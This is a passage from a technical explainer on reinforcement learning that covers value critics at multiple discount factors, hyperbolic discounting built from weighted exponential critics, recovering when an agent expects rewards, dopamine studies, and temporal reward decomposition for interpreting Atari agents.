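W_z(s) = E[(γ_z − γ_{z−1}) V_{z−1}(s′) + γ_z W_z(s′)]

This is an ordinary Bellman equation with the value at the next lower discount in place of the reward. For instance, in the state with both rewards, the critics at 0.9 and 0.99 differ by 1.70. One step later, the value at 0.9 is 0.656 and the difference is 1.658, and 0.09 × 0.656 + 0.99 × 1.658 also equals 1.70.

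Splitting the value can improve learning because each component can have its own settings. Romoff and colleagues prove that if the settings match, the features are fixed and the starting weights are suitable, the components always add up to exactly what ordinary TD learning would produce. A short-horizon component can bootstrap after only a few observed rewards, which reduces noise, but any error in it then biases the longer-horizon components. On a ring of five states, with horizons from 4 to 250 steps, TD(Δ) was about as accurate as a single critic, and in some cases significantly more accurate.

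"Separating Value Functions Across Time-Scales" also adds TD(Δ) to PPO and tests it on nine Atari games. The horizon doubles from one component to the next, up to 100 steps. The table compares this version with standard PPO with a critic of the same size. Scores are averages over the last 100 episodes of ten runs.

| Game | Rewards per 100 steps | PPO | PPO with TD(Δ) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wizard of Wor | 1.07 | 2,870 | 2,118 |
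| Zaxxon | 1.15 | 7,006 | 396 |
| Amidar | 4.63 | 611 | 731 |
| Bank Heist | 6.30 | 1,199 | 1,183 |
| Q\*bert | 12.26 | 10,594 | 13,428 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 13.27 | 1,876 | 2,273 |
| Hero | 13.46 | 23,511 | 29,074 |

TD(Δ) did best in games with frequent rewards and failed badly in Zaxxon. Limiting λ to at most 1 for every component raised the Zaxxon score to 3,291. Using only two components, with a longer horizon for the first, brought the results in Zaxxon and Wizard of Wor close to those of ordinary PPO. The failures therefore seem to come more from the choice of horizons and settings than from the decomposition.

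Romoff and colleagues suggest that the components could also help people interpret an agent. If most rewards lie in one distant region, the components show roughly how long the agent must follow its policy to get there. In recorded episodes from two games, the longest-horizon component began to fall well before the agent lost a life, while the shortest ones still tracked immediate events. These are single episodes, so they only illustrate the idea.

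### When each critic assumes its own policy

The formula for the difference requires the expected rewards to be the same in both sums, so both critics must evaluate the same policy. PPO's critics meet this condition because they all learn from what the current policy does. In Q-learning, the usual target for output i, which has discount γᵢ, is

r + γᵢ max Qᵢ(s′, a)

where the maximum is over actions. Each output therefore assumes that the agent will take whichever action that output rates highest.

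Suppose the agent must now choose between X and Y and can't collect both rewards. The output at 0.9 is 0.59, the value of choosing X, while the outputs at 0.99 and 0.999 are 1.34 and 8.19, the values of choosing Y. The difference between the outputs at 0.9 and 0.99 is 0.75. That difference would be 0.36 if the agent always chose X and 1.34 if it always chose Y. Of the 0.75, 0.36 comes from giving X's reward more weight, and the other 0.39 comes from switching to Y.

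An analyst who assumed that all three values came from a single policy could wrongly explain them with a reward of 1 after 5 steps and another of about 9.9 after 322 steps. No policy collects two rewards, and nothing happens at step 322.

The preferred action can also switch back as the discount rises. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) gives an example in which one action yields a reward of 10 immediately and the other yields rewards of 0, 50 and −50 on successive steps. The second action is better only for discounts between about 0.28 and 0.72. Outputs at 0.2 and 0.9 would therefore estimate returns under one policy, and an output at 0.5 would estimate them under the other.

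Horde contains both types of critic. A prediction demon evaluates a policy that the engineer specifies, while a control demon evaluates the policy that is greedy with respect to its own estimates. An engineer can subtract the estimates of two prediction demons that differ only in their discount, but generally not those of two control demons, whose policies may differ.

### Agent57's family of discounts

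*Agent57* was the first agent to beat the human benchmark on all 57 Atari games. It learns 32 policies, each with its own discount factor, between 0.99 and 0.9999, and its own weight on a bonus for reaching new situations. Policies that weight the bonus heavily have shorter horizons than those that mainly pursue the game score. At the start of each episode, a selection algorithm picks one of the 32, based mostly on which have recently earned the highest undiscounted scores.

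The game Skiing shows why a choice of discounts helps. Its only reward comes at the end of the run and depends on the total time, with five seconds added for each missed gate. An earlier agent, R2D2, could beat the human score in Skiing with a fixed discount of 0.9999, which gives a horizon of about 11 minutes of play, but using that discount in every game made training very unstable. Agent57 soon settled on a high discount in Skiing, although it still needed 78 billion frames to pass the human score. In Hero it generally chose a low discount with a large bonus for new situations, and in Gravitar and Beam Rider it moved from low discounts to higher ones during training. Giving R2D2 a choice of discounts, without the bonus, raised the number of games in which it beat the human score from 52 to 54.

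Agent57's value estimates are a poor source for measuring when rewards arrive, because two of the 32 can differ due to the discount, the exploration bonus or the policy. The network estimates the game score and the bonus separately, so an analyst can leave out the bonus, but each estimate is still based on its own choice of best actions.

### Recent agents with shared and separate policies

In *Q(γ_H)*, Albelaihi and Altahhan (2026) train five Q outputs with discounts from 0.70 to 0.99, each bootstrapping from its own best action. The agent acts on a weighted average of the outputs. The weights favour short horizons when the actions look about equally good and long horizons when one action stands out. On Mountain Car, where a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, episodes averaged 203.6 steps over training, compared with 216.5 when the five outputs had equal weights.

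Albelaihi and Altahhan also examine the gap between the highest and lowest output as a possible sign of uncertainty. On Mountain Car, the average gap rose from 15.5 early in training to 27.8 late in training. But the reward is −1 per step, so with 136 steps left, even perfect critics with discounts of 0.70 and 0.99 would give about −3 and −75. The outputs all start at zero, so a growing gap may just mean that the long-horizon outputs are becoming more accurate.

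Samiei and colleagues train ten critics with horizons from 2 steps to infinity. They avoid the policy problem by averaging the next values in each target over the agent's actual action probabilities, so all ten critics evaluate the same policy. A small network learns how to weight the critics in each state. The agent adapted to three grid tasks in a row and always learned to reach a large, time-limited reward in the third. But in about half of the runs, the weights in that task favoured discounts that perform worse when used alone, so the weights don't reliably indicate which horizon a task needs.

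In *Short-to-Long*, each network's target uses that network's own best action on Atari, while on simulated robots a single actor supplies the next action for all four critics. *Composite Q-learning* (2019) also uses a single actor in its version of TD(Δ) for stored data.

| Method | Next action that the targets assume | Same policy at every discount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Romoff and colleagues, with PPO | The current policy's | Yes |
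| Sherstan and colleagues, on Atari | A fixed agent's | Yes |
| Samiei and colleagues | Average over the agent's policy | Yes |
| Che and colleagues, on robots | The single actor's | Yes |
| Che and colleagues, on Atari | Each network's own best | No |
| Albelaihi and Altahhan | Each output's own best | No |
| *Agent57* | Each policy's own best | No |

Even in the rows marked "yes", critics can lag behind a policy that is still changing, and long-horizon critics usually lag the most. An analyst can avoid both problems by training new critics after the agent has finished learning. On Atari, Sherstan and colleagues ran a trained agent without changing it, recorded its rewards and the activations of its last shared layer, and trained their critics on the recordings. The same recordings can train a critic at any discount, whatever discount the agent used.

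## Hyperbolic discounting built from exponential critics

An agent can also combine the outputs of critics that use different discount factors. With suitable weights, their sum estimates a return that no single γ can produce. Researchers have mostly used this to build hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies a reward t steps away by 1/(1+kt), where k sets how steeply this factor falls at first.

With k = 1, the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Postponing an immediate reward by one step halves its value, but postponing it from step 9 to step 10 reduces it by only 9%. Under exponential discounting, each extra step reduces the value by the same percentage.

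### Preferences that reverse

Fedus and colleagues describe a choice between $1 million today and $1.1 million tomorrow. Many people would take the money today. If the two dates were 365 and 366 days away, many would wait the extra day.

A hyperbolic discounter can prefer $1 million today to $1.1 million tomorrow, yet prefer the larger sum when both offers are a year further away. With k = 1 per day, tomorrow's $1.1 million is worth $550,000 today, so the agent takes the million. A year ahead, the two offers are worth $2,732 and $2,997, so it prefers to wait. The offers tie when the first is nine days away. An exponential discounter always values the later offer at 1.1γ times the earlier one, so its preference never changes.

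Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that only exponential discounting has this stability, as *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011) recounts. Any other rule whose weights depend only on the delay from the present is time-inconsistent, meaning that the agent can abandon its best plan merely because time has passed. Strotz gave the example of people who start saving for Christmas in January and spend the money on a summer vacation. Some protect themselves with accounts they can't easily withdraw from.

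### A danger of unknown size

Experiments suggest that people, monkeys, rats and pigeons discount roughly hyperbolically. Peter Sozou showed in 1998 that an agent has good reason to discount this way if it doesn't know how dangerous its environment is.

If the hazard rate λ is known and constant, the chance of surviving t steps is e^(−λt). This equals γ^t with γ = e^(−λ), the survival reading of the discount from the first section. Now suppose the agent knows only that λ is constant, and its belief about λ follows an exponential distribution with mean k. The chance of surviving t steps is then an average over all possible hazard rates:

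∫ (1/k)e^(−λ/k) · e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k)/(1/k + t) = 1/(1+kt)

where the integral runs from 0 to infinity. The curve flattens because survival is itself evidence of safety. After t steps, the expected hazard rate has fallen from k to k/(1+kt). With k = 0.05, it starts at 0.05 per step and falls to 0.025 after 20 steps and 0.005 after 180.

Other beliefs give other curves. If every hazard rate between 0 and k is equally likely, the weight is (1 − e^(−kt))/(kt).

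In a task that never ends, the hyperbolic value of a steady reward is infinite, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* proves that bounded rewards have a finite value under the wider family of discount functions (1 + t/β)^(−α) if α is above 1. The ordinary hyperbola has α = 1, so the task must end to guarantee a finite value.

### Why one critic can't learn the curve

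With k = 1, a state that leads to a reward of 1 immediately and a state that leads to a reward of 10 after nine steps both have a hyperbolic value of 1. One step before the first state, the value is 1/2, and one step before the second, it is 10/11, or about 0.91. No update that uses only the next state's value can produce both numbers, so hyperbolic values have no ordinary Bellman equation.

Ko and Huh (2026), in *Beyond the Bellman Recursion*, trace the problem to two separate properties. Let D(s, t) be the weight that an agent at time s gives to a reward at time t. The recursion requires

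D(s, t) = D(s, u) · D(u, t)

for every time u in between, so that discounting in two stages gives the same result as discounting all at once. A critic that ignores the clock also requires D to depend only on the delay, t − s. Under mild conditions, only exponential discounting has both properties.

### The weighted sum

Each exponential critic does have a Bellman equation, and Sozou's average over hazard rates is also an average over discount factors. Substituting γ = e^(−λ) gives the identity that Fedus and colleagues use:

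1/(1+kt) = ∫ w(γ) γ^t dγ, with w(γ) = (1/k)γ^(1/k − 1)

where γ runs from 0 to 1. A value is a weighted sum of expected rewards, so the same mixture works for values:

Q_hyp(s, a) = ∫ w(γ) Q_γ(s, a) dγ

as long as every Q_γ evaluates the same policy. An agent can train only finitely many critics, so it replaces the integral with a sum over a rising series of discounts:

Q_hyp(s, a) ≈ Σ (γ_{i+1} − γ_i) w(γ_i) Q_{γ_i}(s, a)

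At k = 1, w(γ) is 1 for every γ, so the hyperbolic value is a plain average over all discounts between 0 and 1. We can check this with ten critics, each weighted 0.1, whose discounts are 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, the midpoints of ten equal intervals.

| Delay (steps) | Hyperbolic weight | Average of ten critics | One critic at γ = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
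| 5 | 0.167 | 0.165 | 0.031 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.087 | 0.001 |
| 50 | 0.020 | 0.008 | practically 0 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.001 | practically 0 |

The average is within 5% of the hyperbola up to 10 steps, but it falls much too fast later because the highest discount factor has a horizon of only 20 steps. Using more critics improves the fit. *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations* (2009) describes an earlier model of animal learning that combined 200 exponential learners with evenly spread discount factors and produced a nearly perfect hyperbola.

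More critics can't fix the tail if the discounts stop at some maximum γ_max, as they must for stable training. Even an infinitely fine sum then gives a weight of

γ_max^(1/k + t)/(1+kt)

so the curve eventually falls exponentially. For small k, w(γ) also has a sharp peak near 1, which made the first approximations of Fedus and colleagues less accurate. An equivalent integral, of x^(kt) for x from 0 to 1, avoids the peak. It uses critics with discounts x^k and weights them only by the widths of the intervals.

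### Pathworld

Fedus and colleagues tested the method in Pathworld, where the agent makes a single decision. Path i takes i² steps and gives a reward of i at the end, so longer paths give larger rewards but expose the agent to danger for longer. The agent trains without danger. In each test episode, the environment draws an unknown hazard rate from an exponential distribution with mean 0.05. The true value of path i is therefore i/(1 + 0.05i²).

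The table shows the mean squared error of the value estimates over all paths.

| True hazard rates | Agent's discounting | Error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exponential, mean 0.05 | Hyperbolic, k = 0.05 (correct) | 0.002 |
| | Hyperbolic, k = 0.1 | 0.493 |
| | Hyperbolic, k = 0.025 | 0.814 |
| | Hyperbolic, k = 0.2 | 1.281 |
| | Best single exponential | 0.566 |
| Uniform, same mean | Hyperbolic | 0.235 |
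| | Exponential, γ = 0.975 | 0.266 |
| | Exponential, γ = 0.95 | 0.470 |
| | Exponential, γ = 0.99 | 4.029 |

The environment's true values are hyperbolic by design, so the near-perfect first row confirms that the finite sum works. The other rows give weaker support to the paper's claim that hyperbolic discounting is more robust. When k is twice its correct value, the error is slightly lower than with the best exponential discount, but when k is half its correct value, the error is higher. Under uniform hazards, the hyperbolic agent is only slightly more accurate than the best exponential one. However, an engineer would first have to find that exponential discount, and a poor choice can be far less accurate.

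More accurate values don't necessarily lead to better choices. With γ = 0.975, the agent picks the right path, although it values path 10 at 0.80 instead of 1.67. The error would matter if the best path were unavailable and the agent had to rank the others.

The highest discount matters too. With the correct k, lowering γ_max from 0.999 to 0.99 raised the error from 0.002 to 0.233.

### Atari and the value of extra outputs

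For Atari, Fedus and colleagues started from Rainbow, an agent that adds several improvements to DQN. They had it estimate values at several discount factors and choose actions using the hyperbolic sum of those estimates. The modified agent beat ordinary Rainbow on 14 of 19 randomly chosen games, with three runs per game.

A second agent had the same extra outputs but acted only on the one with the largest discount factor. It did nearly as well, and the difference was not significant. The gains therefore came from training the shared network on several horizons, not from choosing actions by hyperbolic values. The effect varied across the full set of games. The extra outputs raised the Seaquest score from 11,792 to 64,985 but lowered the Private Eye score from 21,591 to 889.

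Fedus and colleagues expect hyperbolic discounting to help only if the hazard rate is uncertain and the agent must choose between small early rewards and large late ones. Atari games have little uncertainty of this kind. The settings the paper lists for the agents with extra outputs suggest another explanation. With k = 0.01 and a maximum discount of 0.99, the formula for the capped sum gives weights proportional to 0.99^t/(1 + 0.01t), which fall faster than 0.99^t. If the hyperbolic agent also used these settings, it was more short-sighted than the exponential agent, and its weights lacked a hyperbola's long tail.

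### New levels in Procgen

Procgen is a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels. Agents typically train on 200 levels and are tested on new ones, where episodes vary widely in length. In *Hyperbolically Discounted Advantage Estimation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Nafi, Ali and Hsu (2022) argue that this variation makes the hazard rate uncertain. They gave PPO five value outputs and combined the five advantages hyperbolically. Test scores improved by up to 200% over ordinary PPO, and the method did well on more than half of the tasks. The experiment didn't include an agent with five outputs whose choices were based on exponential discounting, so it can't separate the effect of hyperbolic discounting from that of training the extra outputs.

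Ali, Nafi and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Multi-Horizon Learning for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, used a version of Rainbow to compare a hyperbolic agent with one that acted on the largest of the same five discounts. The hyperbolic agent scored higher overall across the 16 games, but its advantage was small in most games and absent in some.

The largest discount factor was again 0.99, so the hyperbolic agent's weights fell faster than those of the agent it beat. A shorter horizon could explain some of the gain. After tests on four games, Ali and colleagues dropped the agent that acted on the smallest discount factor, and they didn't try the ones between the smallest and the largest.

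### A plan the agent won't follow

In Pathworld, the agent cannot revise its choice. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) gives an example in which it can. An agent with k = 1 can buy a gym membership for a reward of −1, then exercise for −16, then enjoy the benefits for 30. It can also end the episode by going home, for a reward of 0, either before buying or before exercising.

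At the start, the full plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the agent buys the membership. Once it has paid, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so it goes home. It ends up with −1, the worst of the three possible outcomes as valued at the start.

A critic's estimate can be even further off. In standard Q-learning, which Fedus and colleagues use, each critic's estimate assumes the agent will take the actions that are best under that critic's discount factor. If γ is above 0.53, the estimate assumes the agent will exercise, and otherwise that it will go home. Averaging over all discounts gives a value of 1.76 for buying the membership, although no single policy is worth more than 1 and the agent's actual behaviour is worth −1.

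Dasgupta and Maskin (2005) point out in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting* that Sozou's theory doesn't justify this change of mind. An agent that has survived should infer that the danger is probably low and become more patient. After one step with k = 1, its chance of surviving another rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Exercising is then worth −16 + 30 · 2/3 = 4, so the agent sticks to its plan. The agent that goes home is still using the original estimate of 1/2, which ignores the evidence from its own survival.

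Dasgupta and Maskin offer uncertainty about when a reward will arrive as a different reason for reversals. A blackbird may wait for blackberries, which ripen later than raspberries but contain more calories, partly because they might ripen early. As time passes and they don't, this chance shrinks, and the raspberries, which should be ripe soon, can become the better choice. The bird benefits from switching, so the reversal isn't inconsistent.

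### Changing the weights as time passes

An agent can follow its original hyperbolic plan if it keeps track of the time. The Bellman equation then holds again, with a discount of (1+kt)/(1+k(t+1)) at step t and a separate value for each state at each time step.

*Decoupling Time and Risk* shows how to do this with the same exponential critics. Let w_i be the weight of critic i at the start, including the width of its interval. At step t, its weight becomes

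w_i γ_i^t / Σ_j w_j γ_j^t

This applies Sozou's reasoning to critics. Each γ_i stands for a possible level of danger, and survival shifts weight towards the safer ones. In the ten-critic example, the critic with γ = 0.95 starts with 10% of the weight and has 65% after nine steps.

The researchers compared this agent with four others on 50 Atari games, with three runs per game.

| Compared with | Games in which reweighting did better | Median improvement |
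| --- | --- | --- |
| Hyperbolic agent that restarts its clock | 39 | 18.1% |
| The same agent with the time as an input | 33 | 8.0% |
| Agent with the same ten discounts that acts on the largest | 36 | 17.0% |
| Agent with a single discount of 0.99 | 40 | 51.3% |

Here, unlike in the experiments by Fedus and colleagues, the hyperbolic agent did better than an exponential one with the same extra outputs. But the exponential agents didn't receive the time as an input. When the clock-restarting agent also received the time, the hyperbolic agent's improvement over it shrank by more than half, so some of the advantage over the exponential agents may come from this input. Training also lasted only 40 million frames instead of the usual 200 million.

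Some researchers want to keep preferences that restart at every moment, for instance to model people. The usual solution is an equilibrium, a policy that the agent never has reason to depart from, given what it will do later. For example, an agent that expects to skip the gym doesn't buy a membership. Ko and Huh compute such policies without a critic. Their method simulates the future from the current state, calculates how a small change in that state would alter the return, and uses the result to choose an action. On an investment problem with hyperbolic discounting, the method's average error in how much to consume was 0.0035, compared with 0.466 for PPO. The method requires a differentiable simulator or learned model.

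Weighted critics can also produce curves that rise before they fall. Jarboui and Akakzia (2022), in *Delayed Geometric Discounts*, train a second critic whose target includes the first:

Q₁(s, a) = E[r + γ₀Q₀(s′, a′) + γ₁Q₁(s′, a′)]

If both discounts are 0.99, Q₁ weights a reward t steps away by (t+1) · 0.99^t, so a reward 100 steps away counts about 37 times as much as an immediate one. Agents with such objectives solved mazes with misleading early rewards and learned some simulated robot tasks from less data than SAC. But an update that improves the policy under ordinary discounting may not improve it under these weights, and training can cycle between poor policies.

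### Reading the sum and its parts

Like an exponential critic's output, a hyperbolic output is a single number that doesn't show when rewards arrive. The near and far states from earlier both have a hyperbolic value of 1. The ten-critic average is 1.00 for the near state and 0.96 for the far one, and the difference is entirely approximation error.

The separate outputs distinguish the two states easily. All ten critics give 1 for the near state, but for the far state the critic at 0.55 gives 0.05 and the critic at 0.95 gives 6.30. An interpreter should therefore log each critic's output before the agent adds them up.

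If the agent changes the weights over time, the log must also include the step number. With exact hyperbolic weights, the far state has a value of 1 at the start of an episode but 5.26 if the agent reaches it at step 9, even though the reward is 10 and nine steps away in both cases. Each exponential critic gives the same output at both times.

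## Recovering when an agent expects its rewards

An agent's value estimates at a few discount factors narrow down when it expects its rewards. With estimates at enough discount factors, an analyst can in principle calculate the expected reward at every delay, although small errors in the estimates can ruin the result. Training outputs to predict the reward at each delay directly is more robust.

### The timeline inside a set of values

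Let m_k be the expected reward k steps from now. For a fixed state and policy, the value is a function of the discount:

V(γ) = m₀ + m₁γ + m₂γ² + m₃γ³ + …

The coefficients are the expected rewards at each time step. At γ = 0, the value is m₀ and the slope of the value curve is m₁, and the higher derivatives determine the remaining coefficients. Two different sequences of expected rewards therefore can't produce the same curve.

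Tano, Dayan and Pouget (2020), in *A Local Temporal Difference Code for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this curve is the Z-transform of the timeline. In continuous time it is the Laplace transform, since γ^k = e^(−ks) with s = −ln γ. Both transforms have inverses, so one could recover every m_k from the values at all discounts.

If all rewards arrive within T steps, exact values at T + 1 different discounts are enough to recover the expected reward at each step, because they give T + 1 equations for T + 1 unknowns. In one test by Tano and colleagues, the only rewards were a reward of 1 after one step and another of 1 after eight steps. The inversion recovered both perfectly from noise-free values.

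An agent that has a timeline of its expected rewards can calculate value estimates for any other discount or time limit without further training. In another test, Tano and colleagues shortened a task so that it no longer included the late reward. Estimates based on the timeline were correct immediately, while a method that had learned only the distribution of returns had to relearn that distribution.

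### Why the inversion is fragile

Suppose one state leads to a reward of 1 after 30 steps, and another leads to rewards of 0.5 after 20 steps and 0.5 after 40.

| γ | One reward after 30 steps | Two half rewards | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.0424 | 0.0682 | 0.0258 |
| 0.99 | 0.7397 | 0.7434 | 0.0037 |
| 0.999 | 0.97043 | 0.97048 | 0.00005 |

Choosing a different discount hardly helps. The difference is ½γ²⁰(1 − γ¹⁰)², which reaches a maximum of about 0.031 at γ ≈ 0.933. The weights γ^k change so smoothly with the delay k that moving half of a reward earlier and half of it later barely changes the value.

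To undo this smoothing, the inversion has to combine the values with large weights of opposite signs, which also magnify errors. Suppose an analyst knows that rewards can arrive only after 20, 30 or 40 steps and has values at the three discounts in the table. Solving the equations multiplies the value at 0.999 by about 5.9, −23.3 and 18.6 in the estimates for the three delays. If that value is 1% too high, a single reward of 1 after 30 steps comes out as 0.06 after 20 steps, 0.77 after 30 and 0.18 after 40. The problem gets far worse if a reward could come at any step. (The hyperbolic sum in the previous section doesn't have this problem, because its weights are all positive and add up to about 1.)

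Tano and colleagues therefore use a regularized inversion, which looks for the timeline that minimizes

Σᵢ (V(γᵢ) − Σₖ γᵢ^k mₖ)² + α² Σₖ mₖ²

The first term measures how badly the timeline fits the values, and the second penalizes large rewards, which suppresses the large swings that noise would cause. But regularization also shrinks the recovered rewards and spreads them over neighbouring delays, and both effects grow with the delay. In the test with two rewards, an α of only 0.0001 visibly flattened the later one, even though the values contained no noise. Results were generally better when the discounts were evenly spaced in 1/ln γ, which makes the horizons roughly evenly spaced.

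A fuller version of the method recovers the possible sizes of the rewards too. Each unit has a threshold as well as a discount, and it learns from a signal that is 1 when the reward exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise. Inverting the learned values gives the probability of each reward size at each delay. Since the probabilities for a given delay must add up to 1, the decoder can rescale them to restore the lost height, but it can't restore the lost precision in timing.

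Even perfect probabilities for every delay would not show whether rewards at different delays depend on each other. A 50% chance of a reward at step 5 and a 50% chance at step 6 could mean one certain reward with uncertain timing, or two independent coin flips. To recover the distribution of returns in such cases, Tano and colleagues add units that respond to sums of several consecutive rewards. The number of units then grows with the cube of the resolution.

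### Dopamine neurons with different discounts

Tano and colleagues proposed their method mainly as a theory of the brain. According to a long-standing hypothesis, dopamine neurons in the midbrain signal a TD error. If different neurons used different discounts, the brain would have the set of values needed for the inversion. Two studies published together in *Nature* in 2025 found evidence in mice that the neurons' discounts do vary.

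For *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain* (2025), Masset, Tano and colleagues recorded dopamine neurons in mice performing two behavioural tasks and found that the neurons differed in how steeply they discounted later rewards. Masset says in an account by Harvard's department of molecular and cellular biology that researchers had previously taken this variability for noise. The team also trained artificial networks with several timescales to study the computational benefits.

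Margarida Sousa and colleagues at the Champalimaud Foundation in Lisbon ran the other study, which also looked at the size of rewards. The foundation's *Many Possible Futures* (2025) describes the experiment. The researchers recorded dozens of dopamine neurons while mice smelled odours that predicted rewards of particular sizes or at different delays. Some neurons gave more weight to immediate rewards and others to delayed ones. Separately, some responded more strongly to unexpectedly large rewards and others to disappointments.

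The researchers decoded a map of when a reward might arrive and how large it might be from the whole population of neurons, and the map predicted the animals' anticipatory behaviour. When rewards usually came late, the neurons became more sensitive to delayed rewards, but their ranking by optimism stayed the same. In simulations, agents with such a map made better decisions when rewards changed over time or depended on hunger.

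In rats, the discount also seems to vary between brain regions. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* reports that dopamine signals in the striatum, which receives input from these neurons, reflect different time horizons, longest in the ventral part and shortest in the dorsolateral part.

These results show that dopamine signals contain information about timing, but not that the brain inverts a transform to use it. Successful decoding is also weak evidence of which code the neurons use. Tano and colleagues simulated neurons using the code they had proposed, then read them with a decoder designed for a rival code. That decoder recovered the distribution of reward sizes almost as well as the correct one did. Most neuroscience experiments also have only one reward per trial, so the decoder doesn't have to separate overlapping rewards, as it would in most games.

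### One output for each delay

*Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) introduces Temporal Reward Decomposition (TRD), which avoids the inversion by having the critic predict the timeline of expected rewards directly.

Their introductory example is a drone that can fly up or down in a small grid. The upper path leads to a treasure chest worth 4 points, and the lower path leads to four coins worth 1 point each. With γ = 0.95, the critic's values are 3.26 for up and 3.52 for down. The numbers are close, but the rewards behind them are very different:

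| Delay (steps) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |
| Down | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |

Both paths pay 4 points in total, so the drone prefers to fly down only because the coins arrive earlier.

For each action, a TRD critic outputs the discounted expected reward at each of the next N steps, plus one number for the total discounted expected reward after that. These N + 1 numbers add up to the ordinary Q value, so the agent can still choose the action with the highest sum.

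Training only the sum with the usual loss didn't produce the correct timeline, which makes sense because many timelines have the same sum. Each output therefore needs its own target. Suppose the drone has just moved down without a reward, and the critic's outputs for the best action in the next state are 1, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.86, with a remainder of 0. The algorithm constructs the targets for the previous state in three steps:

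1. Multiply all the next state's outputs by γ, which gives 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81 and 0.
2. Move each one a place later, since a reward k steps from the next state is k + 1 steps from the previous one. The last predicted reward moves into the remainder.
3. Put the reward the agent has just received, here 0, in first place.

The result is 0, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.86, with a remainder of 0.81, as in the table. All the outputs use the same next action, the one with the highest sum, so the timeline describes a single policy. Q critics at several discounts, by contrast, can each describe a different policy.

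Because a long timeline needs many outputs, Towers and colleagues let each output cover a group of w steps. With two steps per group, the outputs for the lower path become 0.95, 1.76 and a remainder of 0.81, while those for the upper path become 0, 0 and a remainder of 3.26. Thirty steps need 30 outputs if each covers one step, but six if each covers five. The loss function printed in the paper omits the discount within the first group, so a reimplementation that uses groups needs to add it.

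### Retraining Atari agents

Towers and colleagues tested TRD on DQN agents that other researchers had trained on Breakout, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man. They trained a new network for each game, first on the original agent's stored experience and then through four million steps of play. An extra term in the loss pulled the new policy towards the original one. The table shows the scores from one training run with N = 25 and single steps.

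| Game | Original agent | Retrained agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Breakout | 386.9 | 399.0 |
| Space Invaders | 1,324 | 1,444 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,433 | 2,756 |

Across three runs per setting, neither the number of outputs nor the size of the groups significantly lowered the final scores. The new critics' summed values also ended up close to those of the old critics. Each run took about seven hours and processed about 10% fewer steps per second than ordinary DQN, partly because imitating the old agent required extra calculations.

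For their explanations, Towers and colleagues used N = 40 at γ = 0.99. At that discount, the first 40 steps of a steady stream of rewards contribute only 33% of its value, so two-thirds would be in the remainder. Covering 95% would take about 300 steps, or 30 groups of ten.

The agents' outputs support three kinds of explanation. The simplest is a plot of the expected rewards over the next 40 steps. In one Space Invaders position, the critic predicted a reward every eight or nine steps. The peaks at steps 6 and 15 were sharp, but the predictions for the third and fourth rewards were spread over several steps. In a Breakout position, the peaks were about 15 steps apart. Because DQN clips rewards and these games have no negative ones, Towers and colleagues read each undiscounted prediction as the probability of a reward at that step.

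The second kind shows which parts of the screen influence a prediction. In Breakout, the network relied heavily on the area around the ball to predict the next reward, and relied more on the bricks to predict a reward 40 steps away. An ordinary critic allows this analysis only for the total value.

The third compares two actions in a position from the submarine game Seaquest. Firing led to an earlier reward than doing nothing, but the predictions for the two actions soon became the same. This suggests that the agent would probably fire a moment later anyway. A reader couldn't have distinguished a short delay from a small permanent loss using only the gap between the two Q values.

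These examples are plausible, but Towers and colleagues mostly check them against what a person would expect from the game. A stronger test would compare the predicted rewards with the rewards the agent then received.

### Sums over a fixed number of steps

A critic can also predict the total reward over the next h steps, with a separate output for each h. Zhang and colleagues used such outputs in their experiments on discount mismatches. De Asis, Chan and colleagues (2019), in *Fixed-Horizon Temporal Difference Methods for Stable Reinforcement Learning*, study the method in more detail. If V^h is the discounted total over h steps, subtracting one total from the next gives the reward at a single delay:

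V^(h+1)(s) − V^h(s) = γ^h m_h

This subtraction is much safer than inverting values across discounts, but it can still magnify errors. If the reward is 1 per step and γ = 1, the totals for 200 and 201 steps are 200 and 201. A 1% error in either total is about twice the reward the analyst wants to find.

De Asis and colleagues were mainly interested in stability. Ordinary TD learning can diverge when it combines bootstrapping, function approximation and data from another policy. With fixed horizons, each output bootstraps from the output for a shorter horizon, never from itself. The one-step output learns the immediate reward, which is a stable target. Once that output settles, the two-step output also has a stable target, and so on. This argument doesn't fully apply to a network with shared layers, because it depends on the outputs having separate weights.

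The basic method updates H outputs at every step to cover H steps. If each target contains n observed rewards before bootstrapping, the algorithm needs only H/n outputs. For 100 steps and n = 10, this reduces the work from 100 operations per step to 19, but the timeline then shows only blocks of ten steps. The reduction doesn't directly apply to learning the best policy, because each horizon can have a different best action and the algorithm needs all of them.

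### Explaining a policy without changing it

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues, 2025) uses fixed-horizon learning to explain a trained policy. The method treats the policy as a black box and trains separate predictors, called explainers, which can predict rewards or the probability of an event at each future step when the agent follows the policy.

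They tested the method on a small taxi game with limited fuel. Each move subtracts 1 point and uses one unit of fuel, and there is a 10% chance that the taxi gets stuck in traffic and uses the fuel without moving. Picking up the passenger earns 10 points, dropping them off earns 20, and running out of fuel loses 100.

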